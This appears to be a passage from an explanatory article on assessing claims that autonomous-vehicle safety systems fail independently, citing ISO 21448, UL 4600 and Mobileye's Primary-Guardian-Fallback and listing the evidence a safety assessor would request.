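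In Tempe nothing had malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. ISO 21448 covers such cases, in which a system works as built but its design is inadequate for the situation. Engineers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, including unknown ones. Driving Vision News reports that Mobileye uses this standard for errors that engineers can reproduce on a test track, such as failing to respond to a baby lying on the road. The company relies on Primary-Guardian-Fallback for rare errors that it cannot predict or reproduce, which are also the errors for which independence is hardest to check.

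UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The company therefore has to support any claim that its two systems fail independently. None of the three standards sets a maximum error correlation for driving controllers, so the assessor has to judge whether the evidence of independence is good enough for the failure rate the company claims.

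### Evidence an assessor should request

An assessor who wants to test a claim of redundancy should ask the company for:

- A list of everything the systems share, including sensors, power, clocks, maps, driving rules, training recordings, labelling companies and pretrained models. "Independently developed" may only mean that two teams wrote the code.
- Failures of each system on the same drives, with counts of how often both failed and how often both made nearly the same mistake. The company should report fog, darkness, roadworks and other hard conditions separately, because an average over easy roads hides the overlap.
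- The value of c or the error correlation used in the safety calculation, the data behind it, and the result if the true value is ten or a hundred times higher.
- The fallback's failure rate in scenes where the main system had already failed. Its average rate on ordinary roads is much less relevant.
- The exact rule for resolving conflicts, tests of the part that applies it, and what the car does if that part breaks down.
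- Missed failures, needless interventions per hour, and the time between the first sign of conflict and the car's response, all measured on drives that engineers did not use to set the thresholds.
- Crashes and near misses in which the systems agreed, and scenes in which they agreed with each other but a human driver acted differently.
- Logs from production cars showing that the second system is switched on and has authority to act. In Tempe, a description of the Volvo's factory equipment would have listed automatic braking.
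- New joint tests after each software update. An update that trains both systems on the same recent failures may improve each of them while making their remaining mistakes more alike.
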